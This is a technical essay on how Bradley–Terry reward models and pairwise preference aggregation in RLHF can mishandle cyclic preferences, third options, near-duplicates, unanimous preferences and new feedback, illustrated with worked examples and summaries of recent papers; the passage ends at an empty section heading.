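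$$\mathcal{L}(r) - \mathcal{L}^* = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p \,\|\, \tilde p_\phi)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p_\phi \,\|\, \sigma(\Delta r))\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}}$$

Here $\bar p$ is the true rate at which annotators prefer one response to another, and $\tilde p_\phi$ is that rate averaged over all pairs with the same features $\phi$. The model predicts this rate as $\sigma(\Delta r)$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in score. The embedding loss measures what the features don't capture, and the agreement cost measures how far the remaining preferences are from any that the score expresses.

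Their example gives the three responses in a cycle the features (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). A model that uses only the first feature cannot tell the first response from the third. One of these beats the second response two thirds of the time and the other loses to it two thirds of the time, so the average is 50%, which a constant score fits perfectly. The agreement cost is therefore zero, and the embedding loss is 0.057 per comparison. If the model uses both features, the embedding loss is zero and the agreement cost is 0.057. The second feature exposes the cycle but does not reduce the total loss.

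For the general case, Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound for reward models with $d$ features, provided that the predictions are no more extreme than the averaged rates:

$$\text{excess loss} \;\ge\; 2e_d + \tfrac12\, k^2 q_d, \qquad k = \log\frac{0.5+\delta}{0.5-\delta}$$

The first term, $e_d$, is the mean squared gap between $\bar p$ and $\tilde p_\phi$, and it cannot grow when developers add features to the existing ones. The second term contains $q_d$, the chance that three random responses form a cycle in which each beats the next at a rate of at least $\tfrac12+\delta$. Cycles that include a lopsided comparison count for less. As $e_d$ shrinks, the model's features come to reflect the cycles in the true preferences, and the bound approaches a floor that depends on those preferences and not on the features.

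The paper describes this as a tradeoff in which richer features increase the cycle term, but it proves only that a lower limit on that term never falls as features are added. The term itself may rise or fall. With perfect fitting and unlimited data, adding features never raises the lowest possible total loss, because the model can ignore the new ones. In experiments on synthetic data, joke ratings and sushi rankings, however, the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. Cycles alone cannot produce that pattern, so imperfect fitting probably contributed. Richer features are still worth having, but they won't make a single score fit a cyclic preference.

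### How often do judges produce cycles?

Researchers can test a language model judge for cycles, where it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, by having it compare every pair in a set of responses. A judge that chose at random would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible outcomes of three comparisons are cycles.

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, ran this test on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries. Four models judged eight summaries of each of 30 documents, giving 56 triples per document. On coherence, the share of triples that were cycles ranged from 0.8% (Llama-3.1-70B) to 4.1% (Mistral-Small-3.1), but between a third and a half of the documents contained at least one cycle.

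Even a low rate of cycles can affect many documents. If cycles occurred independently in 0.8% of triples, about 36% of documents would contain at least one, and 33% of Llama's documents did. Mistral's cycles were much more concentrated. Half of its documents had none, while in the worst document 30.4% of triples were cycles, more than random choice would produce. Gupta and Kumar attribute such cases to summaries of nearly equal quality.

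Longer answers seem to be harder. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which covers a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5 on a similar test.

Much of the inconsistency comes from the order in which a judge reads the two responses. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) presented every pair in both orders and dropped the verdicts that changed. At most 1.7% of the remaining triples were cycles, and four of the eight sets of results had none.

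Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, also showed the judges each pair of answers in both orders. Thirteen models judged six answers to each of 650 questions. When the answers came from six models of very different ability, the most consistent judge, Gemini-2.5-Pro, gave conflicting verdicts on 7% of pairs. When all six came from one model, the figure was 25%. This harder test is closer to policy training, where the reward has to distinguish between several outputs of the same policy.

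Feng and colleagues also measured the smallest number of verdicts, out of 30 per question, that would have to change to give a consistent ranking. For Gemini-2.5-Pro on the harder set, the average was 4.08. This is a poor measure of cycles because every pair with conflicting verdicts needs at least one change, and those pairs account for 3.75 of the 4.08. Graduate students also gave conflicting verdicts, on 33% of the harder pairs, but a different student judged each order, so the figure includes disagreement between people.

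### Noise or real structure?

One response is to treat cycles as errors and remove them. *ELSPR* (2025) proposes removing non-transitive judgements from the data used to train judges. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) corrects the verdicts instead. The usual procedure records a tie whenever a judge's answer changes with the order of the responses. TrustJudge adds up the judge's probabilities for "win", "lose" and "tie" across the two orders and picks the verdict with the highest total.

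With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, this cut the share of five-response sets containing a contradiction from 15.2% to 4.4%. (These rates are not comparable with the cycle rates above, because a set of five contains ten triples and the count includes contradictory ties.) Exact agreement with human-checked verdicts rose from 80.4% to 81.6%, and from 72.1% to 78.9% for the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B. Many of the contradictions were evidently mistakes, since removing them made the judges more accurate.

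Feng and colleagues also had a judge write one set of criteria per question and apply it to every pair, which reduced conflicting verdicts by 16%. This suggests that judges otherwise change their criteria from pair to pair. A judge that looks at tone in one comparison and accuracy in the next will produce cycles that don't come from random error.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue that many cycles have this kind of structure. They collected repeated choices from seven models and tested a condition that the choices must satisfy if they come from a single score with independent, identically distributed errors. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. In nearly every combination of model and task, the violations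 were too large for sampling error to explain, and they persisted when the prompt wording and option order stayed fixed.

One example of a preference cycle comes from the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

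Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models, each with its own ranking. In most cases the mixture predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ranking, and it improved predictions most on the Moral Machine and on comparisons of atomic half-lives. In human answers to the Moral Machine, 59% of choices fell into a group that protected children and pregnant women, and 26% fell into a group that protected doctors and executives. A single score would average the two groups' preferences and might not describe either group accurately.

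However, half-lives and city populations, two of the four tasks, have correct answers. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third of 50 US cities in two of its inferred rankings and 41st in the main one. Preserving this structured confusion in a reward model would be undesirable. No one has confirmed the inferred rankings by other means, such as examining the models' reasoning, and Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated errors could look much the same.

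If a cycle disappears when the judge sees both orders, it is best treated as noise, and a single score loses nothing by removing it. A cycle on a matter of values that survives repeated questioning is more likely to be real, but a single score will remove it too. Developers can estimate how much of their comparison data is cyclic before training. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) describes the Hodge decomposition, which separates the data into a part that a ranking explains and cyclic parts that no ranking can. The same paper reports that weaker judges are more intransitive, which fits the noise explanation better.

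### Dog, cat and feline

IIA comes from the formula for choice probabilities. When annotators pick a favourite from a list $Y$, the standard extension of the Bradley–Terry model is

$$P(y \mid Y) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y' \in Y} e^{r(y')}}$$

Dividing the probability of one response by that of another cancels the sum and leaves $e^{r(y)-r(y')}$. The odds between two responses therefore don't depend on which other responses are on the list.

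*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong et al., 2024) shows how this goes wrong with three guesses at someone's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". Half the population loves dogs, and the other half loves cats and doesn't mind whether the guess is "cat" or "feline".

| | Dog | Cat | Feline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices between two words | 50% | 50% | not offered |
| Choices among three words | 50% | 25% | 25% |
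| Prediction of the IIA model for three words | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Adding a synonym for "cat" should not make anyone like dogs less. But because the synonym splits the choices for "cat", the odds of dog against cat change from 1:1 to 2:1, which violates IIA even though no one's preferences have changed. Such synonyms are common in text, where almost any answer has many near-equivalents.

The failure can reward the policy for producing answers that most people don't want. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer one kind of answer and 40% prefer another, and each query offers two answers of the popular kind and one of the other. The majority splits its vote evenly, so the choice rates are 30%, 30% and 40%. To match them, the model must score the unpopular answer above each popular one by $\log(0.4/0.3)$, or 0.29. If each query offered one answer of each kind, the popular one would lead by $\log(0.6/0.4)$,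 or 0.41. Converting each choice into pairs afterwards, by recording that the winner beat every other answer, doesn't help, because the unpopular answer still beats each popular one by 40 to 30.

Xu and colleagues prove a general version. Let each query contain $n$ answers drawn from the starting policy, which produces the popular kind with probability $\zeta$. If annotators don't distinguish between answers of the same kind, then with unlimited data and $n \ge 3$ the trained policy produces only the unpopular kind whenever the majority's share is below

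$$\frac{\zeta - \zeta^n}{1 - \zeta^n - (1-\zeta)^n}$$

With $\zeta = 0.8$ and four answers per query, a majority of 66% is not enough to win. The more often the starting policy already produces popular answers, the more those answers split the vote. With two answers, the expression equals one half, so any majority wins.

They also tested a real reward model, built on a small version of PaLM 2, using answers to "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Simulated annotators chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time. The reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases when trained on pairs, but in less than 50% when trained on queries with one GPT-3.5 answer and three from GPT-4. The experiment used a single question, but it shows that the problem also occurs outside toy models.

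Most preference data come in pairs, which protects ordinary reward models and DPO from this failure. Inclusive learning, which uses the logarithm of the policy's probability for a response as its reward, fails even with pairs. Suppose there are ten ways to write the popular answer and 100 ways to write the unpopular one. Matching a 60–40 preference makes each popular wording 1.5 times as probable as each unpopular one, but because there are ten times as many unpopular wordings, the policy gives the popular answer only 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favour long answers, because a long answer has more possible wordings.

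### When a third option changes the winner

Even with pairwise comparisons, adding an option can reverse what a trained policy chooses. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example with five people choosing a colour. Three rank blue first, red second and green third. The other two rank red first, green second and blue third. Blue beats both red and green by three votes to two.

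The standard fit nevertheless ranks red first. When every pair appears equally often, Bradley–Terry training matches each option's total wins, so it ranks options by how many head-to-head votes they receive, which is the Borda count. Red gets seven votes (five against green and two against blue), blue gets six and green gets two. The fitted scores are about 0.31 for red, 0 for blue and −1.24 for green. The model predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, but only 40% do. Without green in the data, it would have correctly predicted 40%.

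Maura-Rivero and colleagues confirmed this by training copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, on 2,048 simulated comparisons. The policy trained on a reward model almost always answered "blue" when red and blue were the only options, but switched to almost always answering "red" when green was added.

In the dog and cat example, annotators' choices violated the IIA assumption inside the choice model. Here the learned scores still obey that assumption, since red's lead over blue is a fixed number whatever else is on the list. But the whole procedure violates IIA as social choice theorists define it, which requires that the group's ranking of red and blue depend only on how each person ranks those two. Red's lead also depends on comparisons that involve green. The reversal is a result of misspecification, because if the Bradley–Terry model were true of the population, extra comparisons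 with green would leave the gap between red and blue unchanged, apart from sampling error.

One could defend the answer "red". With green included, we can see that red's supporters put blue last, whereas blue's supporters put red second, so red may be the better compromise. But then whoever chooses the dataset's responses can influence the winner, and few developers consider this when choosing them.

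Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose aiming for a maximal lottery instead. This is a random choice among responses that no other choice, random or fixed, can beat on average in a majority vote. If one option beats every other head to head, the lottery always picks it. In a symmetric cycle of three options, it picks each a third of the time. A copy of Gemma trained with a method that approximates this rule answered "blue" whether or not green was an option. Given cyclic preferences, it named each colour about 33% of the time. The policy trained on a reward model settled on green, though the preferences gave no reason to favour it. These tests used three colours and artificial voters. The method avoids the problem by no longer giving each response a single score.

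### Near-copies in the training data

Developers who want to keep a score can at least stop duplicates from distorting it. In the earlier two-to-one cycle, all three responses get the same score. If developers add a copy of C to the data, B moves to the top because it beats both copies while A loses to both, even though the copy adds no new information about what people want.

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that even approximate copies of a response can distort the standard fit. To fix this, they weight each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights.

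They illustrate this on a square with responses at three corners, (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), weighted 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the response at (1,1) at (0.9,1) changes the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24, and the two near-copies share the remaining 0.42. In the cycle above, two exact copies of C would share C's original weight, and all three responses would tie again.

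Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit is robust to approximate copies if annotators value similar responses similarly. They also tested it on answers to "Describe Paris", using a language model to simulate annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-copies changed the standard fit's top-scoring topic from romance to art but left the weighted fit's scores roughly the same.

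The method needs a distance measure that reflects what annotators care about. Two answers that differ by the word "not" may be close together in an embedding but differ greatly in value. The weights also correct only for uneven coverage in pairwise data, so they would not restore blue's lead over red in the example, where green is a distinct option rather than a copy. Procaccia and colleagues draw no conclusion about how common harmful near-copies are in real datasets.

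## Can training reverse a unanimous preference?

In the colour and near-copy examples, each response's score could be set independently. Fitting scores this way can reverse a majority preference, as it did in putting red above blue, but not a unanimous one. That guarantee fails for real reward models, which compute all their scores from one set of weights. Ge and colleagues proved that a reward model can reach the lowest possible loss on complete rankings from every voter and still score B above A when every voter prefers A.

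### Why free scores respect unanimity

Suppose every voter ranks all the responses, every pair appears equally often in the data, and the model can give each response any score. The Bradley–Terry fit then ranks responses by Borda count, the total number of votes each receives across all pairs. If every voter prefers A to B, A gets all the votes between them. Against any third response C, A gets at least as many votes as B does, because every voter who ranks B above C also ranks A above C. A therefore has a higher Borda count than B, and so a higher score.

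This works because the fit can move the score of one response and leave the others where they are.

### When responses share weights

Ge and colleagues study shared weights in a model they call linear social choice. The score is $r(y) = \eta^\top \phi(y)$, with the features $\phi(y)$ held fixed. Halpern and colleagues call this an analytically convenient special case. Each voter $i$ also has weights $v_i$, which the learner doesn't know, and prefers the response with the higher $v_i^\top \phi(y)$. The learner receives every voter's ranking and returns a single $\eta$.

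Sharing weights makes many rankings impossible. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) give the example of three responses with one feature, whose values are 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks them 2, 1, 0 and a negative weight ranks them 0, 1, 2, so no weight can produce the other four orders. They also prove that every ranking is possible if the responses outnumber the features by at most one and their feature vectors are affinely independent. A model with 4,096 features could therefore rank 4,097 such responses in any order, but many preference datasets are much larger.

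There is always an $\eta$ that ranks every unanimous pair correctly, because each voter's own weights do. The theorem shows that minimising the loss may not find such an $\eta$. This holds for any convex loss that grows as the score disagrees more strongly with a voter, including the Bradley–Terry loss. The proof uses two groups of voters and six responses, three of them near-copies of the other three.

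### One voter and a limit on the weights

Hollender and Kraiczy explain the failure with an example that has only one voter. Let the voter's weights be (0.5, 1), and let responses A, B and C have features (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.1, 0.1). The voter values them at 0.5, 0 and 0.05, and so prefers A to C and C to B. Now require the learned weights to have length 1, meaning that their squares sum to 1. Here are three candidates:

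| Learned weights | A's lead over B | A's lead over C | C's lead over B | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.447, 0.894), the voter's own direction | 0.447 | 0.402 | 0.045 | 1.677 |
| (0.707, 0.707), where B and C tie | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0 | 1.495 |
| (0.998, 0.055), the lowest loss | 0.998 | 1.093 | −0.094 | 1.344 |

The weights that minimize the loss give C a lower score than B, although the only voter prefers C. The voter's own direction ranks all three pairs correctly but has a higher loss.

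The loss depends on the size of each lead as well as its sign. A's leads over B and C come almost entirely from the first weight, so a large first weight makes both leads large. B and C are so close that no weights of length 1 could give C a lead over B of more than 0.14. C leads B only if the second weight exceeds the first, which cuts A's lead over B from about 1 to less than 0.71. This raises the loss on A's comparisons by more than it can lower the loss on the comparison between B and C.

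Hollender and Kraiczy compare the limit on the weights to a budget. Long comparisons, between responses with very different features, have the most influence on how training allocates it, and so do comparisons in a direction that many others share. Without the limit there would be no conflict, because the weights (50, 100) rank all three responses correctly, with leads of 50, 45 and 5 and a total loss of 0.007. But developers often limit the weights, for example by penalizing large ones.

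### Disagreement has the same effect

When several voters disagree, the disputed pairs limit the size of the weights, even if no one imposes a limit. If two thirds of the voters prefer one response and a third prefer the other, the lead that minimizes the loss for that pair alone is 0.69. A much larger lead would give the minority's choices almost no probability, which would raise the loss.

The following invented example has the same structure as one of Hollender and Kraiczy's proofs. Two principles, helpfulness and harmlessness, act as voters, and helpfulness counts twice. The only features are the two ratings, from 0 to 100:

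| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Fitted score, with E at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 40 | 95 | 0 |
| F | 41 | 96 | −0.016 |
| G | 50 | 55 | 0.42 |
| H | 90 | 0 | 0.87 |

Both principles prefer F to E, and they disagree about the other five pairs. If every pair appears equally often, the best linear Bradley–Terry fit is

$$r = -0.0048 \times \text{helpfulness} \;-\; 0.0117 \times \text{harmlessness}$$

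plus any constant. Both weights are negative, so F scores below E because it is better on both counts.

These weights fit the trade-offs in the data well, even though they look absurd. From E to G to H, helpfulness rises and harmlessness falls. Helpfulness has two votes out of three, so the score should rise. If E and F had to share a single free score, the best fit would put G 0.52 and H 0.88 above it, so G would be more than halfway up to H. G is only a fifth of the way from E to H in helpfulness but about two fifths of the way in lost harmlessness, so penalising harmlessness gives better spacing than rewarding helpfulness. Only the comparison between E and F counts against this solution, and it hardly affects the loss because the two differ by just one point on each rating.

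A score with a weight of 0.017 on helpfulness and zero on harmlessness would rank all six pairs as the majority does, including F over E, and would raise the average loss per comparison only from 0.652 to 0.656. Someone watching the training loss would be unlikely to notice which of these two scores they were getting.

In both examples, the reversed pair consists of two similar responses with nearly equal scores, so the error is too small to matter among the four responses in the table. But a policy can produce other responses, and the fitted formula gives its highest possible score, 1.30, to a response with zero helpfulness and zero harmlessness. That is well above the score for H.

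### Larger models and better data

Hollender and Kraiczy proved that unanimity can still fail when the linear score is replaced with a polynomial of any fixed degree in the features, so the linear score's simplicity does not fully explain the failure. Their construction needs 8 responses for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. They place the responses so that a single polynomial of the allowed degree achieves the ideal scores, and that polynomial decreases in a direction that all the voters like.

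They proved a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For every fixed width of at least two, the best-fitting network can reverse a unanimous preference under some limit on the size of its parameters. They conjecture that the same holds for deeper networks and for transformers, the type of network used in current reward models.

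The proofs of these theorems fix the size of the model and then use responses chosen to make it fail, so they don't show how often failures occur. For a given dataset, a large enough model can score every response independently, and the Borda argument then guarantees that the model preserves the unanimous preferences in the data. That guarantee doesn't cover pairs outside the data, and policy training will depend on many of those.

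Better data can keep training from reversing a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy consider an ideal dataset in which comparisons cover every direction of feature space equally and all have the same length. If at least two voters have different directions, a linear reward model trained on this dataset preserves every unanimous preference, including those about pairs that never appear in the data. This holds for the Bradley–Terry loss and a broad class of other convex losses.

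The proof relies on symmetry. In such data, each voter's contribution to the loss depends only on the learned weight vector's length and its angle to that voter's direction. At a given length, a smaller angle means a lower loss. If the learned weights reverse a unanimous preference, one can tilt them towards the direction that all the voters like, without changing their length, so that their angle to every voter's direction shrinks. This lowers every voter's contribution to the loss, so the original weights cannot have minimized it.

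Developers can equalise the lengths by dividing each feature difference by its length before they compute the loss. In the one-voter example, this is just enough to lift C back above B. Covering the directions evenly is much harder. It may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones, and no realistic dataset will come close to covering every direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how much data would be enough. They also show that Bradley–Terry training can reverse a unanimous preference even when the directions are covered evenly, if comparisons are longer in some directions than in others.

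### Should the majority win every pair?

Pairwise majority consistency is a more demanding axiom. If some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the learned scores must reproduce that ranking. Majority consistency is weaker and requires only that if more than half the voters rank a response first, it gets the highest score. Bradley–Terry training violates both axioms, even when each response's score can vary freely. In the colour example, it scored red above blue although three of the five voters ranked blue first.

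Hollender and Kraiczy prove that linear training can violate pairwise majority consistency even on their ideal dataset, but they question whether that is a defect. Suppose 51% of voters share one direction and 49% share another. The axiom requires the learned ranking to match the first group's exactly, or the second group's if two percentage points of the voters change sides. Many people would prefer a compromise. The axiom is even less attractive when the voters are principles, because helpfulness and honesty could then outvote harmlessness on every pair.

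Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects reduce the votes on each pair to the majority's verdict before training the reward model. Ge and colleagues prove that linear training on such verdicts satisfies pairwise majority consistency. But they also prove that any rule that uses only majority verdicts and must output a linear score will sometimes violate unanimity. Such a rule cannot distinguish a 51% majority from a unanimous vote. To prove this, they construct a set of verdicts that no linear score can fully reproduce, so the rule must reverse at least one. For any ranking the rule might return, some group of voters would produce exactly those verdicts and agree unanimously on a pair that the ranking reverses.

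### Choosing only among scores that respect unanimity

Ge and colleagues' own solution is to make unanimity a condition that the score has to meet. Their rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, works as follows:

1. For each response, count how many others it beats by majority vote. This is its Copeland score.
2. Discard every linear score that reverses a unanimous pair.
3. Among the linear scores that remain, find the response with the highest Copeland score that any of them can rank first, and fix it in first place.
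4. Fill second place in the same way, keeping first place fixed, and continue to the bottom of the ranking.

In the example with two principles, the Copeland order is H, G, F, E. A score based on helpfulness alone produces this order, so the rule returns it, placing F above E. Ge and colleagues prove that the rule satisfies unanimity, pairwise majority consistency and majority consistency. It also satisfies a limited form of monotonicity in feedback. If someone moves the top response up in their ranking, it stays first.

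The rule assumes that each voter's preferences are linear in the features. If they are not, there may be no linear score that ranks all the unanimous pairs correctly, and then, as Nasipuri and colleagues point out, the rule cannot fill even the first place in its ranking. The rule also returns only a ranking, while policy training uses the gaps between scores. Many sets of weights produce the same ranking with different gaps, and the rule gives no basis for choosing among them.

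Kemeny's voting rule, which picks the ranking that disagrees with the voters on the fewest pairs, also has this problem. It respects unanimity when any ranking is allowed, but Ge and colleagues found that it can violate unanimity when it must pick a ranking that a linear reward function can produce.

### Adding slack

Nasipuri and colleagues drop the assumption that voters' preferences are linear. They allow each response in the data its own correction, which they call slack:

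$$r(y) = \eta^\top \phi(y) + \varepsilon_y$$

They then minimise the total slack, $\sum_y |\varepsilon_y|$, while requiring the preferred response to lead by at least a small margin in every unanimous pair and every majority pair. If the majority preferences contain a cycle, they drop enough majority pairs to break it but never drop a unanimous pair. Each weight must lie between −1 and 1, because otherwise multiplying all the weights by a large number could make the margins too easy to satisfy. The result is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently.

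If the three responses have feature values 0, 1 and 2, and the voters rank the response with value 1 first, then 2, then 0, no linear score can produce this ranking. With a weight of 1 and slack of 1.001 for the response with value 1, the scores become 0, 2.001 and 2, which give the voters' ranking.

Slack measures how far a linear score falls short of the axioms. If the total slack is zero, a linear score satisfies them. A positive total can mean either that no linear score does or that the required margin is wider than weights between −1 and 1 can achieve. The total also depends on the margin, so totals computed with different margins are not comparable.

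Slack exists only for responses in the data, so developers must score the policy's new responses with the linear part alone, and the program guarantees nothing about that part. In one of Nasipuri and colleagues' examples, four responses have feature values −3, −2, −1 and 60, and a single voter ranks them −1, −2, 60, −3. Minimising slack gives a small negative weight. Without the slack, that weight reverses the voter's preference on four of the six pairs, while a positive weight would reverse only two. They therefore propose a second version of the program, which also penalises the linear part whenever it misses a required margin. In this example, it gives a positive weight but uses more slack. This version usually leaves fewer reversals, but it isn't guaranteed to eliminate them.

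### A test on people's rankings

Nasipuri and colleagues tested both versions on the Habermas Machine dataset, which Google DeepMind collected for a study of AI-assisted deliberation. In each of its 2,710 small elections, five people ranked four statements written by a language model. The main test used 500 questions, with 2,000 statements in all, and a standard sentence-embedding model supplied 768 features per statement. The percentages show how many pairs each linear score reversed, with slack left out:

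| Method | Unanimous pairs | Other majority pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |
| Minimum slack | 0.65% | 1.91% | 1.59% |
| Minimum slack with penalty | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |

The Bradley–Terry row is evidence that training reverses unanimous preferences on real rankings as well as in constructed examples. Unanimity was also fairly common in these data. The three percentages in each row imply that about a quarter of the pairs were unanimous, whereas five people choosing at random would all agree on about 6% of pairs.

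The improvement from the linear programs is weaker evidence. Nasipuri and colleagues counted reversals on the same pairs they had used for fitting. The table therefore shows that a program designed to avoid reversing certain pairs succeeds on those pairs, but not which method would do better on new statements. The comparison on majority pairs also favours the programs by design, because they treat a 3–2 vote as a firm requirement, while Bradley–Terry training treats it as weak evidence. The Bradley–Terry optimiser was also capped at 100 iterations, so it may have stopped short of its best fit.

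The advantage on unanimous pairs disappears in other tests that Nasipuri and colleagues ran on 500 questions, after compressing the embeddings to fewer features:

| Features | Unanimous pairs reversed: Bradley–Terry | Unanimous pairs reversed: program with penalty | All pairs reversed: Bradley–Terry | All pairs reversed: program with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8.34% | 9.26% | 25.71% | 23.48% |
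| 200 | 6.70% | 8.44% | 24.40% | 22.12% |
| 250 | 6.29% | 8.04% | 23.91% | 20.60% |
| 500 | 3.34% | 5.07% | 20.50% | 13.31% |
| 768 (not compressed) | 2.24% | 0.44% | 17.51% | 1.39% |

With 500 features or fewer, ordinary Bradley–Terry training reversed fewer unanimous pairs than the program built to protect them. A likely reason is that the program's penalty treats 5–0 and 3–2 votes alike, so unanimous pairs get no priority when a linear score can't satisfy every pair. Bradley–Terry training counts each vote, which gives unanimous pairs more influence. Giving unanimous pairs a heavier penalty might correct this, but Nasipuri and colleagues do not report trying it.

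Both methods produced fewer reversals with more features. This fits the theory, since adding features brings a linear score closer to a free one, at least on the responses used for fitting.

### Do ordinary preference data avoid the problem?

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why training on human feedback works so well in practice if it violates so many axioms. They answer that developers usually have only one annotator judge each pair, so every recorded win rate is 0% or 100%. If the scores are unconstrained, Bradley–Terry training then ranks responses by how many others they beat, which is both their Borda count and their Copeland score. A response that beats all the others therefore gets the highest score, and if the recorded verdicts form a consistent ranking, training recovers it.

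The theorem is correct but less reassuring than it appears, because the "majority" here is a single annotator. If 60% of people prefer A to B, a single annotator will still choose B 40% of the time, and training will reproduce that choice. Xiao and colleagues call the result largely incidental, a by-product of keeping annotation costs down.

The theorem doesn't cover unanimity, which can fail even with free scores if each pair has only one verdict. If the verdicts form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, all three scores come out equal, even though the only verdict on A and B favours A. This failure is mild, because it is odd to call a single vote unanimous.

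For pairs with several annotators, Xiao and colleagues recommend training on the majority verdict. They prove that this satisfies unanimity and all the majority axioms when scores are free and every annotator gives a complete ranking. But Ge and colleagues' impossibility theorem applies to this kind of rule when the score has to be linear. The two results are compatible because responses share weights only in the linear case.

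Assigning one annotator to each pair does not remove the effect of sharing weights across pairs. An annotator who values helpfulness may choose the more helpful but riskier answer in one pair, while another who values caution may choose the safer answer in a similar pair. No pair has conflicting votes, but the same weights have to fit both choices, so disagreement limits them as it did with E, F, G and H. The one-voter example fails even without disagreement.

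Developers often cannot tell from data of this kind whether a preference is unanimous. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) observe that current practice extracts only about one bit per voter. They prove that, in a linear model, one comparison from each voter is still enough to select a response that maximizes the sum of the voters' utilities. No other response can be better for everyone, because its sum would then be higher. Their method therefore respects unanimity when choosing a winner, even though nobody has observed which preferences are unanimous. One comparison per voter cannot reveal how widely the voters' utilities are spread, so it does not support a rule that also tries to limit inequality.

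Xiao and colleagues' defence is weakest when the voters are principles. A developer who collects a separate verdict for each principle has several votes on every pair and can see exactly where all the principles agree. The principles will often conflict on the remaining pairs, because helpfulness and harmlessness favour different responses to many risky requests. The fit above gave both of them negative weights under these conditions.

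## Does new feedback always move the scores the right way?

Unanimity concerns a fixed set of comparisons, but developers often collect more feedback and retrain. Monotonicity in feedback requires that the new comparisons never push a score the wrong way. Fageot and colleagues formalise this by ordering datasets. Write $D \preceq_A D'$ if adding comparisons that A wins outright, or changing existing comparisons in A's favour, turns $D$ into $D'$. A learning rule is monotone if, for every response A,

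$$D \preceq_A D' \;\Longrightarrow\; r_{D'}(A) \ge r_D(A)$$

When annotators also report how much better A is, a verdict of "slightly better" is a reason to shrink A's lead if the model had predicted an easy win. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026), which combines comparisons with ratings, proves that a new observation leaves the score unchanged only if it equals the value the model predicted.

People who give feedback will probably assume that monotonicity holds. In *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020) call it a kind of participation incentive, because anyone who compares A with B knows that the answer can only move the scores in the intended direction. Fageot and colleagues warn that without this assurance, honest annotators may want to withdraw their data or may start answering tactically.

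### How a preferred response loses score

Fageot and colleagues show the failure with a linear reward. Suppose A has the value 1 on a single feature and B has the value 2. With weight $\eta$ on that feature,

$$r(A) = \eta, \qquad r(B) = 2\eta, \qquad r(A) - r(B) = -\eta$$

Learning that A is better raises $-\eta$, which lowers $\eta$, so both scores fall.

If the weight starts at 1, one gradient step of size 1 on the Bradley–Terry loss reduces it to 0.27. The scores of A and B drop from 1 and 2 to 0.27 and 0.54. If training continues until the weight reaches −1, the scores are −1 and −2, and A scores higher than B, as the annotator wanted. But a response C with the value 0 on this feature always scores 0, so it moves from below both A and B to above both, although nobody compared it with any other response.

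With more features, a gradient step of size $\alpha$ on the comparison changes the weights by $\alpha s\,(\phi_A - \phi_B)$, where $s = \sigma(r(B) - r(A))$ is always positive. The scores therefore change by

$$\Delta r(A) = \alpha s\, \phi_A^\top(\phi_A - \phi_B), \qquad \Delta r(B) = -\alpha s\, \phi_B^\top(\phi_B - \phi_A)$$

A's score does not fall as long as $\phi_A^\top(\phi_A - \phi_B) \ge 0$, or equivalently $\phi_A^\top\phi_B \le \|\phi_A\|^2$. In the example, the first product is $1 \times (1-2) = -1$. The condition fails when B's feature vector points in much the same direction as A's but is longer. The condition always holds if the two vectors have the same length.

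Subtracting the two changes shows that A's lead over B grows by $\alpha s\,\|\phi_A - \phi_B\|^2$, which is never negative, so at most one of the two scores can move the wrong way. Bareilles and colleagues prove similar results for neural networks, with the gradient of each score replacing its features. They also show that the lead grows when developers add a comparison with a very small weight and retrain to the new minimum, provided that training had already reached a well-defined minimum. This covers DPO and most related methods.

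### When every response has its own score

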